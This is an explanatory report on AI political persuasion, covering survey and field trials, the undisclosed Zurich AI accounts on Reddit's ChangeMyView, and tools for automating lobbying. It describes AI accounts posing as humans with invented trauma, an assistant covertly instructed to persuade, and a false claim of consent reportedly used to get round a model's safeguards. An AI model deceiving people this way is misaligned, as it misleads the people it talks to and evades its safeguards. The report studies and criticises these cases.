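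The 1% is a realistic assumption. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. Even with an effect of 26 points, close to the largest estimate in the British trial, the campaign would gain 2,600 supporters from its million invitations.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots persuade voters more cheaply than conventional campaigns. They divided the cost of reaching one person by the expected lasting effect, which they based on their first survey experiment. In that experiment, a chatbot and a video of a teacher each raised support for the college fees policy by about 5 percentage points, as measured a month later.

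The estimate of $100 per persuaded voter assumes that 1,000 views of a video advertisement cost $50, or 5 cents each, and that an advertisement has only 1% of its survey effect in real life. This reduces the 5-percentage-point survey effect to 0.05 points, and dividing $0.05 by 0.0005 gives $100.

The cost of a chatbot conversation depended on how people were recruited. Unpaid conversations recruited through Meta advertisements cost $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. Offering participants $1 reduced the total to $2.64 because more people responded. On Prolific, a website where people take paid surveys, a conversation cost $2.39. Dividing these costs by 0.05, the full 5-point effect, gives $74, $53 and $48.

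The comparison depends heavily on discounting the advertisement's effect by 99% and the chatbot's by nothing. The researchers acknowledged this and said that people on Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those who came from Meta. If the advertisement keeps 14% of its effect, the experts' median, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot raises its cost to between $340 and $530. In Google's data, 1,000 views cost $2.70 to $8.10, which would make advertising cheaper than the chatbot even with the 99% discount.

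The study's assumptions favoured chatbots. That is reasonable when looking for the largest plausible risk, but it means the study does not establish that chatbots are cheaper. The study also measured support for a policy, and changing someone's vote could be harder.

Limited audiences are another problem. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that persuaded 5% of them would gain only 5,500 supporters. The researchers estimated that showing the paid Meta advertisement to half of all American adults would yield about 57,000. They thought even this estimate might be too high, because people may be more willing to respond to a university than to a campaign.

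### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

A company that runs a popular chatbot could instruct it to favour a policy whenever a conversation allowed, without having to recruit anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters in three states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to one of three groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

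For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when it fitted naturally, as in a conversation about jobs. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant. At the end, people in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, as in the earlier trials.

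The open conversation changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed it by 1 point, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a more sensitive scale combining three questions, the open conversation had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread), while covert persuasion had a barely detectable effect of 0.034.

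The assistant rarely had an opportunity to mention basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more opportunities, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it connects with everyday topics such as work and money. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

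Lack of exposure does not fully explain the result. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations among people whom the assistant reached. Users whose habits gave the assistant more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but their views did not change more. The messages were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If dense information persuades people, a passing remark should persuade them much less.

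The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because the survey came immediately after it, while some of the covert remarks were weeks old. Among users who had given the assistant a chance to deliver its covert message in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open effect. Part of the difference is therefore probably because the covert effect faded over time. But these users were not a random group, and the researchers chose this comparison only after seeing the data.

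A company could have the assistant raise politics more often, but would risk losing customers. Even the restrained version made users slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although their actual use did not fall noticeably. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that such suspicion can also weaken the persuasion itself.

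### Whether attention is still scarce

Those who expect small effects cite the record of ordinary campaigns. Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. Most people avoid political messages when they can, and those who seek them out tend to have firm views already. Hackenburg and colleagues themselves described attention outside surveys as a "critical bottleneck" for AI persuasion, in a passage that Velez and colleagues quote.

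Rival campaigns can also cancel each other out. If both sides invite a million voters and each wins 300 from the other, neither gains overall. But this requires the two sides to have similar reach and skill, which they will not always have. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the chatbot for Harris moved voters who opposed her more than twice as far as the chatbot for Trump moved voters who opposed him. A party that adopted the technology first would also face no equivalent campaign for a while.

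The opposing view is that people already come to chatbots for information. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, argue that LLMs will inevitably influence elections as they replace search engines. If a chatbot had 50 million users in a country and 1% asked it about an election, it would have 500,000 political conversations without buying any advertising. If a consistent bias won 3 new supporters per 100 people, it would win 15,000 in total. These figures are invented, but the increase from 300 comes entirely from reaching more people.

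An ordinary campaign could share this advantage only by influencing the sources the chatbot uses. A company that gave biased answers to half a million people would leave evidence, since outsiders could ask the chatbot the same questions and compare its replies over time.

The eight-week experiment weakens the case that chatbots can persuade people by slipping politics into other subjects. It provides much less evidence about voters who ask a chatbot directly which candidate to support. These voters have already chosen the subject and may read a long answer carefully, much like participants in the 2025 trials. Velez and colleagues did not test biased answers in conversations about the 2026 midterm elections, which made up only about 0.7% of conversations on their platform. They expect people who raise politics to be unusually engaged and hard to persuade. That seems likely for people who want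 to argue about the news, but less likely for those who ask a chatbot because they are undecided.

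## The undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion, without users' consent, on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who reconsiders because of a reply gives it a delta (∆), a publicly visible mark. The researchers ran accounts that posted AI-written replies without disclosing that they were AI-written, and counted the deltas they received.

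Campaign chatbots are limited by their reach, but this is not a problem on the forum, because people who post there have asked for counterarguments and expect to read them. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft paper, also notes that many earlier experiments relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed.

### How the accounts worked

The software skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned each of the others to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the LLMs that drafted the reply received only the post. In the personalised condition, another LLM inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, and the drafting models received these guesses along with the post. In the "community aligned" condition, the reply came from a version of GPT-4o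 fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas.

The models wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and another LLM judged them in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winning reply after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harmful content.

According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers also told the profiling model that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", though the users had done neither. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded*, interpret the false statement as a way around the models' safety restrictions.

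Many of the replies included invented personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces a comment written as if by a man who had been a victim of statutory rape at 15. Another account criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used an LLM to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. About 43% claimed an identity, such as a profession or a history of trauma, and 65% appealed to personal experience. The LLM may have mislabeled some comments, but any such first-person claims were false because no person had written the comments.

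### The reported success rates

The draft covers replies to 1,061 posts. The researchers left out posts that had since been deleted, which reduced the number to 478.

| Type of reply | Earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Share of expert members with a lower or equal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13% to 25% | 98% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12% to 23% | 96% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5% to 14% | 75% |
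| Human | 2.7% | 2% to 3% | – |

The experts were members who had written at least 30 comments in the year before the experiment and had earned at least 30 deltas before that.

Personalised replies did only 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The British persuasion trial also found very little benefit from personalisation. Profiling people without their permission was the most intrusive part of the Zurich experiment, and it produced no measurable gain. Training a model on successful comments seems to have made its replies less persuasive. But these "community-aligned" replies all came from one model, while the others came from a mixture of three, so the training may not be the reason.

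### The comparison with human commenters

The claim that attracted the most attention was that AI replies did three to six times better than human ones. The researchers randomised posts only among the three AI conditions, so the comparison with humans was not randomised. The human figure is the share of members' direct replies that led to a delta. It includes hasty objections, while every AI reply was the best of 16 candidates and typically ran to more than 200 words.

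Comparing the AI with expert members partly addresses this problem, and the AI still did very well. But its accounts could invent any career or trauma that suited the argument, which honest members cannot do, so some of the gap may reflect lying rather than better argument. Hackenburg and colleagues later tested AI systems and expert humans in the same preregistered experiments, which provide much stronger evidence that AI can out-argue people.

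The missing posts matter as well. More than half of the original 1,061 had disappeared, and a poster who found the replies useless may have been more likely to delete the discussion. The draft does not explain whether the human figure leaves out deleted posts too. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the reported rates imply about 70 successful replies among the remaining 478. Suppose that none of the 583 deleted posts had produced a delta. The AI success rate would then be

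70 ÷ 1,061 = 6.6%

which is still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments, or 7.7%. The AI accounts therefore probably did earn deltas more often than the average member, but the sixfold advantage is doubtful.

Alpert and Adams point out that the researchers did not control for bots or trolls, and that LLMs may sometimes have been persuading other LLMs. The figure for human commenters could also include AI-written comments. Nobody knows in which direction these problems would shift the comparison.

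Deltas are also awarded publicly and can mean fairly little. In a discussion of teachers' pay that the draft reproduces, the poster awards one for "factors that I previously ignored", which is well short of changing sides. Other members may give them out of politeness. Unlike the researchers in the controlled trials, the Zurich team never surveyed people's opinions. People who join a forum to have their views challenged are unusually open to persuasion, so the success rates cannot be applied to ordinary voters.

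### Moderators, Reddit and the university

The researchers contacted the forum's volunteer moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting their data. According to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, more than a month of argument followed before the moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April. The moderators also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. One of their objections, quoted by Search Engine Journal, was that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments authorised by the ethics committee to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

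Reddit banned all the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would send formal legal demands to the researchers and the university.

The researchers wrote in their draft that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university described something short of approval. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that in April 2024 the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers could not have followed it and still run this experiment, because the forum bans undisclosed AI comments.

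It is also unclear who was responsible. The university told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*).

The committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to oppose publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes a reply in which the university described the risks as minimal and the insights as important. The researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data. The university promised stricter review of future studies and consultation with online communities beforehand.

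The moderators had reasonably feared that publication would encourage imitators, but the headline figures had already spread, and withholding the data made those figures harder to check. The archive does not identify the condition or model behind each comment, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not compare the personalised replies with the rest.

### The ethical dispute

The researchers argued that the danger of AI persuasion was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They also called the setting ethical, because people there ask for arguments against their own views.

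The argument about disclosure has some force, because the organisers of influence operations do not label their accounts, and an experiment with labelled accounts cannot show whether unlabelled ones would escape notice. Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene, who study misinformation in Ireland, accept that some research needs deception because people react differently when they expect misleading material. But according to Swissinfo's account of their work, researchers may disguise only the exact purpose of a study, and participants should still know that they are in one and agree to the use of their data.

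The argument about the setting is weaker. Posters had asked for arguments, but they had reason to think that a personal story came from the person it happened to. Someone who reconsiders a view of sexual violence after reading a survivor's account has relied on it as evidence. If the survivor does not exist, that evidence is false, as invented testimony in a federal docket would be. The manual checks also seem to have been lax. The researchers said that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, yet The Decoder describes one that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities.

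Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, worried that forum members who suspect they are arguing with bots may stop taking part in good faith. In a statement quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research said the researchers had also wronged the marginalised groups their accounts impersonated.

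As an alternative, critics pointed to OpenAI, which had measured its models' persuasiveness using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions and recruited testers to evaluate the replies. This method involves no deception, but it tests only how convincing the text is, not whether an AI account could join the community and remain there.

The researchers were therefore right that they needed a live forum to answer some of their questions. But they did not need to invent stories of rape or secretly profile members to find out whether members would notice AI accounts. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a cantonal research ethics commission in Switzerland, told Swissinfo that "bad science is bad ethics". If the value of the results is supposed to excuse the deception, the study's poor comparison with human commenters weakens that excuse.

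### Four months without exposure by members

For four months the accounts took part in a real community devoted to careful argument, and the researchers reported that members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The accounts also gained more than 10,000 points of karma, Reddit's measure of reputation, so members evidently valued much of what they read. This is the experiment's most useful result. It does not depend on the deltas, and a controlled trial cannot show it because the participants have agreed to talk to whatever the researchers put in front of them.

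Some members may have suspected the accounts even though no suspicions surfaced. FauxLiving, an anonymous commenter on another forum, claimed that ChangeMyView's rules prevented members from calling one another bots, and that moderators had deleted one such accusation. This is hearsay, but it would be a simple explanation for the silence.

Reddit was better than its users at detecting the accounts. A spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of them before the researchers disclosed them, and Alpert and Adams say it removed 21 of the 34. They also ask why Reddit left the other 13 in place until the moderators complained. Marketplace's *Controversial Reddit AI study raises wider ethical concerns* (2025) reports that the company has since said it is increasing its efforts to verify that users are human.

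The comments may also have had a recognisable style when read together. Jaidka and Ahmed found far more disagreement and appeals to authority than earlier studies had found in human comments on the forum. The forum's rule that every direct reply must challenge the original post could explain part of the extra disagreement. Still, a moderator who examined hundreds of comments from one account might notice a pattern that no single reader would.

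The operation was small. Its accounts earned 137 deltas, about one a day, and the team said it read every comment before posting it. A propagandist could skip that check and run many more accounts, but this would give the platform more to detect. The accounts also worked mostly alone, with the archive's 1,532 comments spread over 1,515 discussions, whereas the personas in an AI swarm would support one another. Nobody measured the effect on people who read the discussions without posting, although a political campaign would probably care more about them than about the original poster.

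### Field studies since 2025

Some researchers still experiment on Reddit users without asking them. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts, some posing as human, gave awards to users. The researchers said they could not get informed consent under realistic conditions. They planned to explain the experiment afterwards in a public post, because they thought users were unlikely to remember the award. An unexpected award is a much milder intrusion than a false account of rape, but the justification is similar.

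Other designs avoid secrecy. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) covers two trials from 2024 in which groups of recruited participants spent ten minutes discussing the use of AI in healthcare. A bot called Alex introduced arguments that the group had not considered. Some groups saw only the bot's name, while others saw a label such as "AI Participant". The bot widened the range of arguments even when it was labelled. This shows that an AI can contribute to a discussion without pretending to be a person, but the trials took place on a research platform and the bot was not trying to persuade anyone.

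The eight-week experiment on basic income came closer to covert persuasion with consent. Velez and colleagues told participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive information, but kept the assistant's instructions secret. They also set up software to alert them to sensitive or unsafe conversations. Their study shows that researchers can test covert persuasion on people who have agreed to take part.

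But requiring consent limits what researchers can learn. Velez and colleagues invited 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Those who joined were more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general, and knowing they were in a study may have made them warier. They also used a private assistant. In a public forum, researchers would need permission from people who could join a discussion at any moment. No consent-based study appears to have repeated the Zurich experiment there.

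A reader of Retraction Watch suggested that researchers could ask a forum's members in advance whether they would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research, without revealing when they would appear or which accounts would post them. The suggestion drew on the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing its details. The reader suspected that most members of ChangeMyView would have refused.

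## Attempts to automate lobbying strategy

Sanders and Schneier's 2023 argument depended on software being able to both plan a lobbying campaign and write the text for it. A lobbyist has to find the bills that matter to a client, predict the votes, choose whom to approach and what to ask for, and draft the text. Researchers and companies have automated parts of each task, with the most success where the necessary information is public.

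### Finding the bills that matter

John Nay, a researcher at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, tested the first task within two months of ChatGPT's release, in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He gave an OpenAI model the title, summary and subjects of a bill in Congress, along with a company's description of its business from its annual financial filing. He asked the model to assess whether the bill might affect the company, explain why, and rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

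The model correctly identified whether a bill was relevant to a company in 75.1% of 485 cases. Most of the bills were irrelevant, so always answering "no" would have been correct in 70.9% of cases, or only about 20 fewer. OpenAI's previous model was correct in 52.2% of cases, and Nay expected the rapid improvement to continue.

However, accuracy is a poor measure of what a client needs. Always answering "no" would have missed all of the roughly 141 relevant pairs, and missing a relevant bill can cost a company far more than spending an hour on an irrelevant one. A better test would count how many relevant pairs the model found and how many irrelevant ones it wrongly flagged.

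The model also drafted a letter to the sponsor of each bill it classified as relevant. One letter, for the drug company Alkermes, supported a bill that would make Medicare negotiate drug prices, which was probably against the company's interests. After spotting the problem himself, Nay told the model that the company wanted to maximise its profits, and that the letter should give broader reasons for any changes that would help it. The second letter still praised the bill, but asked officials to consider the cost of research and marketing when they negotiated prices.

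Later systems can search for bills as well as judge them. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes CongressRA, an agent that matched ten policy issues to bills in the 2019–2020 Congress and looked up which had become law. Companies now sell similar systems. YesPress' *Fed10 Turned Lobbying Into Software* (2026) describes a start-up whose agents read every bill in Congress and the fifty state legislatures, classify each as a threat or an opportunity for a client, draft an amendment and suggest whom to call. The profile is promotional. It mentions a bill that would have cost one client $10 million a year, but one success doesn't show how many bills the agents miss.

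Finding bills is probably the easiest part of lobbying to automate, because legislatures publish them. Hiring people to do it was also already fairly cheap. Lobbyit's web page *Lobbying Firm for Startups* advertises monitoring from $995 and federal lobbying from $2,500 a month.

### Predicting votes

Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, had LLMs role-play each member of the parliament voting in 47 important votes from 2024. They gave the models basic facts about each member, such as age, country and party, along with anonymised speeches from the debate. The best results came from Meta's Llama 3, which had finished training before the first vote and so could not have memorised the outcomes.

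Llama 3 scored 0.793 on weighted F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed votes and false predictions. Always predicting a vote in favour would have scored 0.666. The member's national party was the strongest predictor. The model predicted the majority position of a political group correctly 86% of the time, but it almost never predicted an abstention. Among centrist and left-leaning groups, most of its errors concerned members who broke with their group.

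A lobbyist already knows how loyal members will vote. If nine of a committee's 11 members have made up their minds, software could predict those nine votes correctly, get the other two wrong, and still be 82% accurate. The European method also relied on speeches that groups make shortly before a vote, when it is usually too late to lobby.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared LLMs with members of Congress on 1,221 floor votes. It left out committee and procedural votes because giving the models enough context for them was much harder. Sanders and Schneier had expected an AI lobbyist to concentrate on committees.

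### Choosing whom to approach

Suppose that a committee has 11 members and a bill needs six votes. Five members will certainly vote yes and four will certainly vote no. Of the two undecided members, Adams has a 0.3 probability of voting yes and Baker 0.6. The bill fails only if both vote no, so its chance of passing is

1 − (0.7 × 0.4) = 0.72

A lobbyist has time to work on one of them, and could raise Adams to 0.5 or Baker to 0.8. The chance of passing would become

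Adams: 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.80

Baker: 1 − (0.7 × 0.2) = 0.86

Baker is the better choice, although the change in probability is the same. Each one's vote decides the outcome only if the other votes no, and Adams is likely to vote no, more so than Baker.

The advice reverses if one of the five firm supporters defects, because the bill then needs both undecided votes.

| | One undecided vote needed | Both needed |
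|---|---|---|
| No lobbying | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Adams raised from 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Baker raised from 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.24 |

Anyone can do these sums with a spreadsheet, but experienced lobbyists are paid to know the probabilities and how far a meeting would change them. If Baker has privately promised a colleague to vote no, the bill's real chance is 0.30, effort spent on Baker is wasted, and raising Adams to 0.5 would add 20 percentage points instead of 8. The sums are also correct only if the two members decide independently. If Baker votes yes whenever Adams does, the bill starts at 0.60 instead of 0.72.

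Some researchers have tried to model how such probabilities change. *Mathematical Modeling, Analysis and Simulation Utilizing Machine Learning Tools* (2025) models how lobbyists, contributions and colleagues move undecided senators towards yes or no on a climate bill. *PoliticalSim* (Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2026) simulates more of the process. Its LLM agents play legislators who hear from interest groups and receive offers of contributions before voting on 100 fictional bills.

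For legislators elected by a district, PoliticalSim weights the district's interests at 0.7 and the party's position at 0.3. Onami and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are assumptions. A researcher can change them to compare theories of politics, but a lobbyist would need the right weights for Baker, which the simulation cannot determine.

### Cicero's planning and negotiation

Lobbyists also bargain, and the best-known test of an AI system that combines planning with bargaining used the board game Diplomacy. Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War, and they need allies to get ahead. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing obliges them to keep their promises.

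Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Meta's Cicero connected a language model to a planning program. The planner first predicted what the other players would do, based on the board and their conversations. It assumed that each player tries to maximise

(expected benefit) − λ × (departure from how people usually play)

The larger λ is, the closer the prediction stays to human habit rather than pure self-interest. The planner then chose a move for Cicero and a move to seek from the other player. The language model turned this pair of moves into a message, such as an offer of support in exchange for help elsewhere, and filters removed messages that made no sense or revealed too much. Cicero revised its plan whenever it sent or received a message.

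Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Players' messages during the games gave no sign that they had recognised it as an AI.

Sanders and Schneier described a similar system, with legislators in place of players, a month after Cicero's results appeared. But Cicero's success seems to have come much more from its planning than from its conversation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports on 24 more games, played with people who knew that an AI was taking part. Cicero won 20. When it suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person made that move 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% when the suggestion came from another person.

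The researchers also had copies of Cicero play one another with different abilities to communicate. Playing as France, the easiest power, added 2.8 supply centres (the territories that count as points) compared with playing as a middling power. The best form of communication added 0.2, which could have been due to chance.

People suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, about twice the rate for messages from other people, although Cicero broke its commitments less often than they did. They marked about 5% of their own messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2% of their messages to each other. A legislator might similarly have fewer qualms about misleading a machine.

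Current LLMs are much better at persuasion than Cicero's small language model and may have closed the gap with people. They also don't need Cicero's special training to play Diplomacy, and *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software for testing any LLM at the full game. The differences between the game and a legislature are harder to overcome. Diplomacy has fixed rules and a visible board, and Meta had records of 125,261 games. Cicero also did not consider how a message would affect a relationship later in the game, but a lobbyist who will need the same senator next year has to.

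### Microlegislation and loopholes

Some of the most valuable lobbying requests are small enough for others to overlook. In a March 2023 article on Schneier on Security, Sanders and Schneier cited a 2013 Massachusetts bill to restrict the commercial use of schoolchildren's data. Privacy advocates liked the bill, but Microsoft's lobbyists had initiated it to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

The political scientist Amy McKay, who coined the term microlegislation for such favours, studied 564 amendments to the Affordable Care Act that a Senate committee considered in 2009. She also examined the positions and campaign contributions of 866 lobbying groups. Some lobbyists' comments had gone directly into amendments, and an amendment was more likely to pass if the group behind it had given money to particular senators on the committee. Sanders and Schneier took this as proof that computers could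 predict which amendments would succeed and work out how to secure them. That is a little optimistic, because groups may give money to senators who already agree with them.

They proposed a three-part system. An LLM trained on past bills and amendments, which the US government publishes in bulk, would generate possible changes. It would also estimate whether a reader would notice what each change did, since LLMs are good at summarising what matters in a document. An economic model would then calculate each change's value to the client, based partly on the regulatory risks that companies must disclose to investors. Finally, a model of the legislature would be used to find a way to get the best change adopted.

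According to Sanders and Schneier, the economic part was the hardest to connect because software would have to turn legal wording into financial quantities. The training data for the first part, which writes hidden provisions, has a less obvious gap. It includes only provisions that somebody eventually noticed, and these may be poor guides to writing one that stays hidden.

No published system appears to combine all three parts, but research on loopholes has made progress on the first. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 32 real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. They gave an LLM each set of rules and a measure of success, but did not ask it to look for loopholes. The LLM proposed strategies, and a simulator estimated their results and rewarded those that scored well. Whenever the LLM found a loophole,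 the researchers' software added a rule to close it and the search continued.

The trained LLM rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the authorities had later closed, and 91% of its strategies matched one of them. Training raised the first figure only modestly, since sampling many answers from the untrained model found 54% of the loopholes. The LLM may also have read about some of the real cases before the experiment. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by testing on 40 invented sets of rules, where the trained model also proposed more strategies outside the known answers than other methods did. All the scores came from a simulator, so they do not show that a court or regulator would have accepted the strategies.

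In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) did similar work on tax law. They translated a selection of tax and company laws into formal rules and had a program search for ways to arrange a multinational company. When they ranked the arrangements by profit after tax, sudden jumps in profit pointed to loopholes. The most profitable group relied on two Dutch provisions used in the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a notorious tax avoidance scheme. But the researchers knew which scheme they were looking for and had chosen the laws accordingly. The bottleneck was translating law into formal rules, which LLMs did unreliably.

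Both studies found weaknesses in existing rules, and a legislature could use the same methods to check a bill before passing it. Somebody would still have to decide which of the flagged weaknesses matter, though, and the number of them may become a problem. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), an LLM flagged 312 ambiguities in just 20 Greek laws, most often vague terms such as "reasonable timeframe".

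Legislators have already used AI to decide what to ask for. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative members of the US House, published a $1.6 trillion budget plan prepared with a tool called the Byrd Bot. Certain budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule requires every provision to affect the budget. Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026) explains that the bot searches documents and writes text designed to comply with the rule. Deseret News (2026) reported that the plan included several policies that the Senate's parliamentarian had ruled out the previous summer.

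The bot's task comes close to what Sanders and Schneier call hacking, because it involves finding wording that satisfies a rule that would otherwise block the policy. Legislative staff have always done this too. The announcement did not show that the bot works, since only a ruling by the parliamentarian could show whether its wording satisfies the rule.

### Drafting the text

Sanders and Schneier (2025) pointed out in *AI Will Write Complex Laws* that AI drafting needs no change in a legislature's procedures, only one legislator or assistant who decides to use it. The practice is now widespread in the US House. Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, summarises a Politico report that congressional staff and outside groups use Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills. The House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put members' proposals into legal form, then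 has to correct them. Someone who has advised the office said correcting the bills takes longer than drafting them from scratch.

That is one anonymous person's judgement, though Politico interviewed eight current and former officials. The office was busy before AI became common. In the 2023–2024 Congress it prepared 30,494 bills, nearly three times as many as members introduced. It now has 78 lawyers, most with less than ten years' service.

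A lobbyist trying to hide a favour in legislation would find a competent AI draft more useful than a bad draft, which attracts lawyers' attention. Tired lawyers would also have less time to ask why a definition had changed. There is no public evidence that anyone has slipped a provision past them in this way.

### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the information that decides a vote is often private. Garrett Reynolds, who runs the start-up UpCodes, told BNN Bloomberg (2024) that he had not understood the danger from a House bill until he spoke to Luther Lowe, a Washington advocate for the start-up investor Y Combinator. The bill failed, and Reynolds had "no doubt" that it would have passed the House without Lowe's help, though he could not really know that. Software could easily have found the bill, but the published text would not have shown how much support it had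 or what might reduce that support.

A lobbying firm could give an LLM its own records, including notes on what each legislator said in meetings. Nay similarly expected private versions of his system to work better with a company's internal data. This would help an established firm with years of notes much more than a citizens' group that has never met with a legislator.

Trust and access are less of an obstacle than they first appear, because software can advise a human lobbyist who meets officials. Y Combinator's *Locke* profiles a start-up, founded in 2026, that describes itself as the first AI-native government affairs firm. Its agents analyse legislation and track contacts, while its own lobbyists take clients to their first meetings. The company says it wants success to depend on "what you make, not who you know", yet it still employs people who know officials. It claimed annual revenue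 of more than $500,000, projected from its first six weeks. About 17 clients paying Lobbyit's lowest price would bring in as much.

A senator meeting with a lobbyist cannot tell whether the lobbyist or an AI system decided whom to approach, what to argue or which amendment to propose. Sanders and Schneier expected this kind of assistance to be undetectable, because people refine the output before anyone else sees it. It is also not obviously improper, since lobbyists have always had researchers. One risk is that nobody notices a mistake. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which tested six LLMs as advisers on Romanian bills, uses the term "cascading bounded rationality" for the way errors build up when the adviser, its user and whoever checks the advice all have limited abilities.

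Donations are harder for AI to replace, and Nay thought they were arguably more influential than any of the writing he had automated. But better planning could make a given sum go further. Sanders and Schneier noted that winning a seat in a state or local body typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. One donor with software to coordinate the effort could influence many such races.

Opponents can buy the same tools. In the committee example, a rival's software would identify Baker too, and its lobbyist might bring Baker back from 0.8 to 0.6. The bill would return to 0.72 after both sides had paid. But a narrow provision may have no organised opponent. If it gives one company $20 million and costs ten million households $2 each, the company will pay a lobbyist but no household will. A consumer group that used AI to read every amendment might spot the provision, but it would still need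 someone to persuade the committee to remove it.

AI companies do not appear to consider human lobbyists obsolete. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that their spending on lobbying rose sharply in the third quarter of 2026, as they faced the prospect of more regulation. This spending is not evidence of how much those lobbyists use AI.

### Lobbying disclosure

Because nobody can reliably detect AI advice, Sanders and Schneier recommend disclosure rules that apply whether or not a lobbyist used it. Existing rules often require disclosure too late or omit important details. North Dakota requires lobbying reports only once a year, when the legislature has probably already made its decision, and nine states do not require lobbyists to report their pay. Some states exempt public testimony from lobbying reports.

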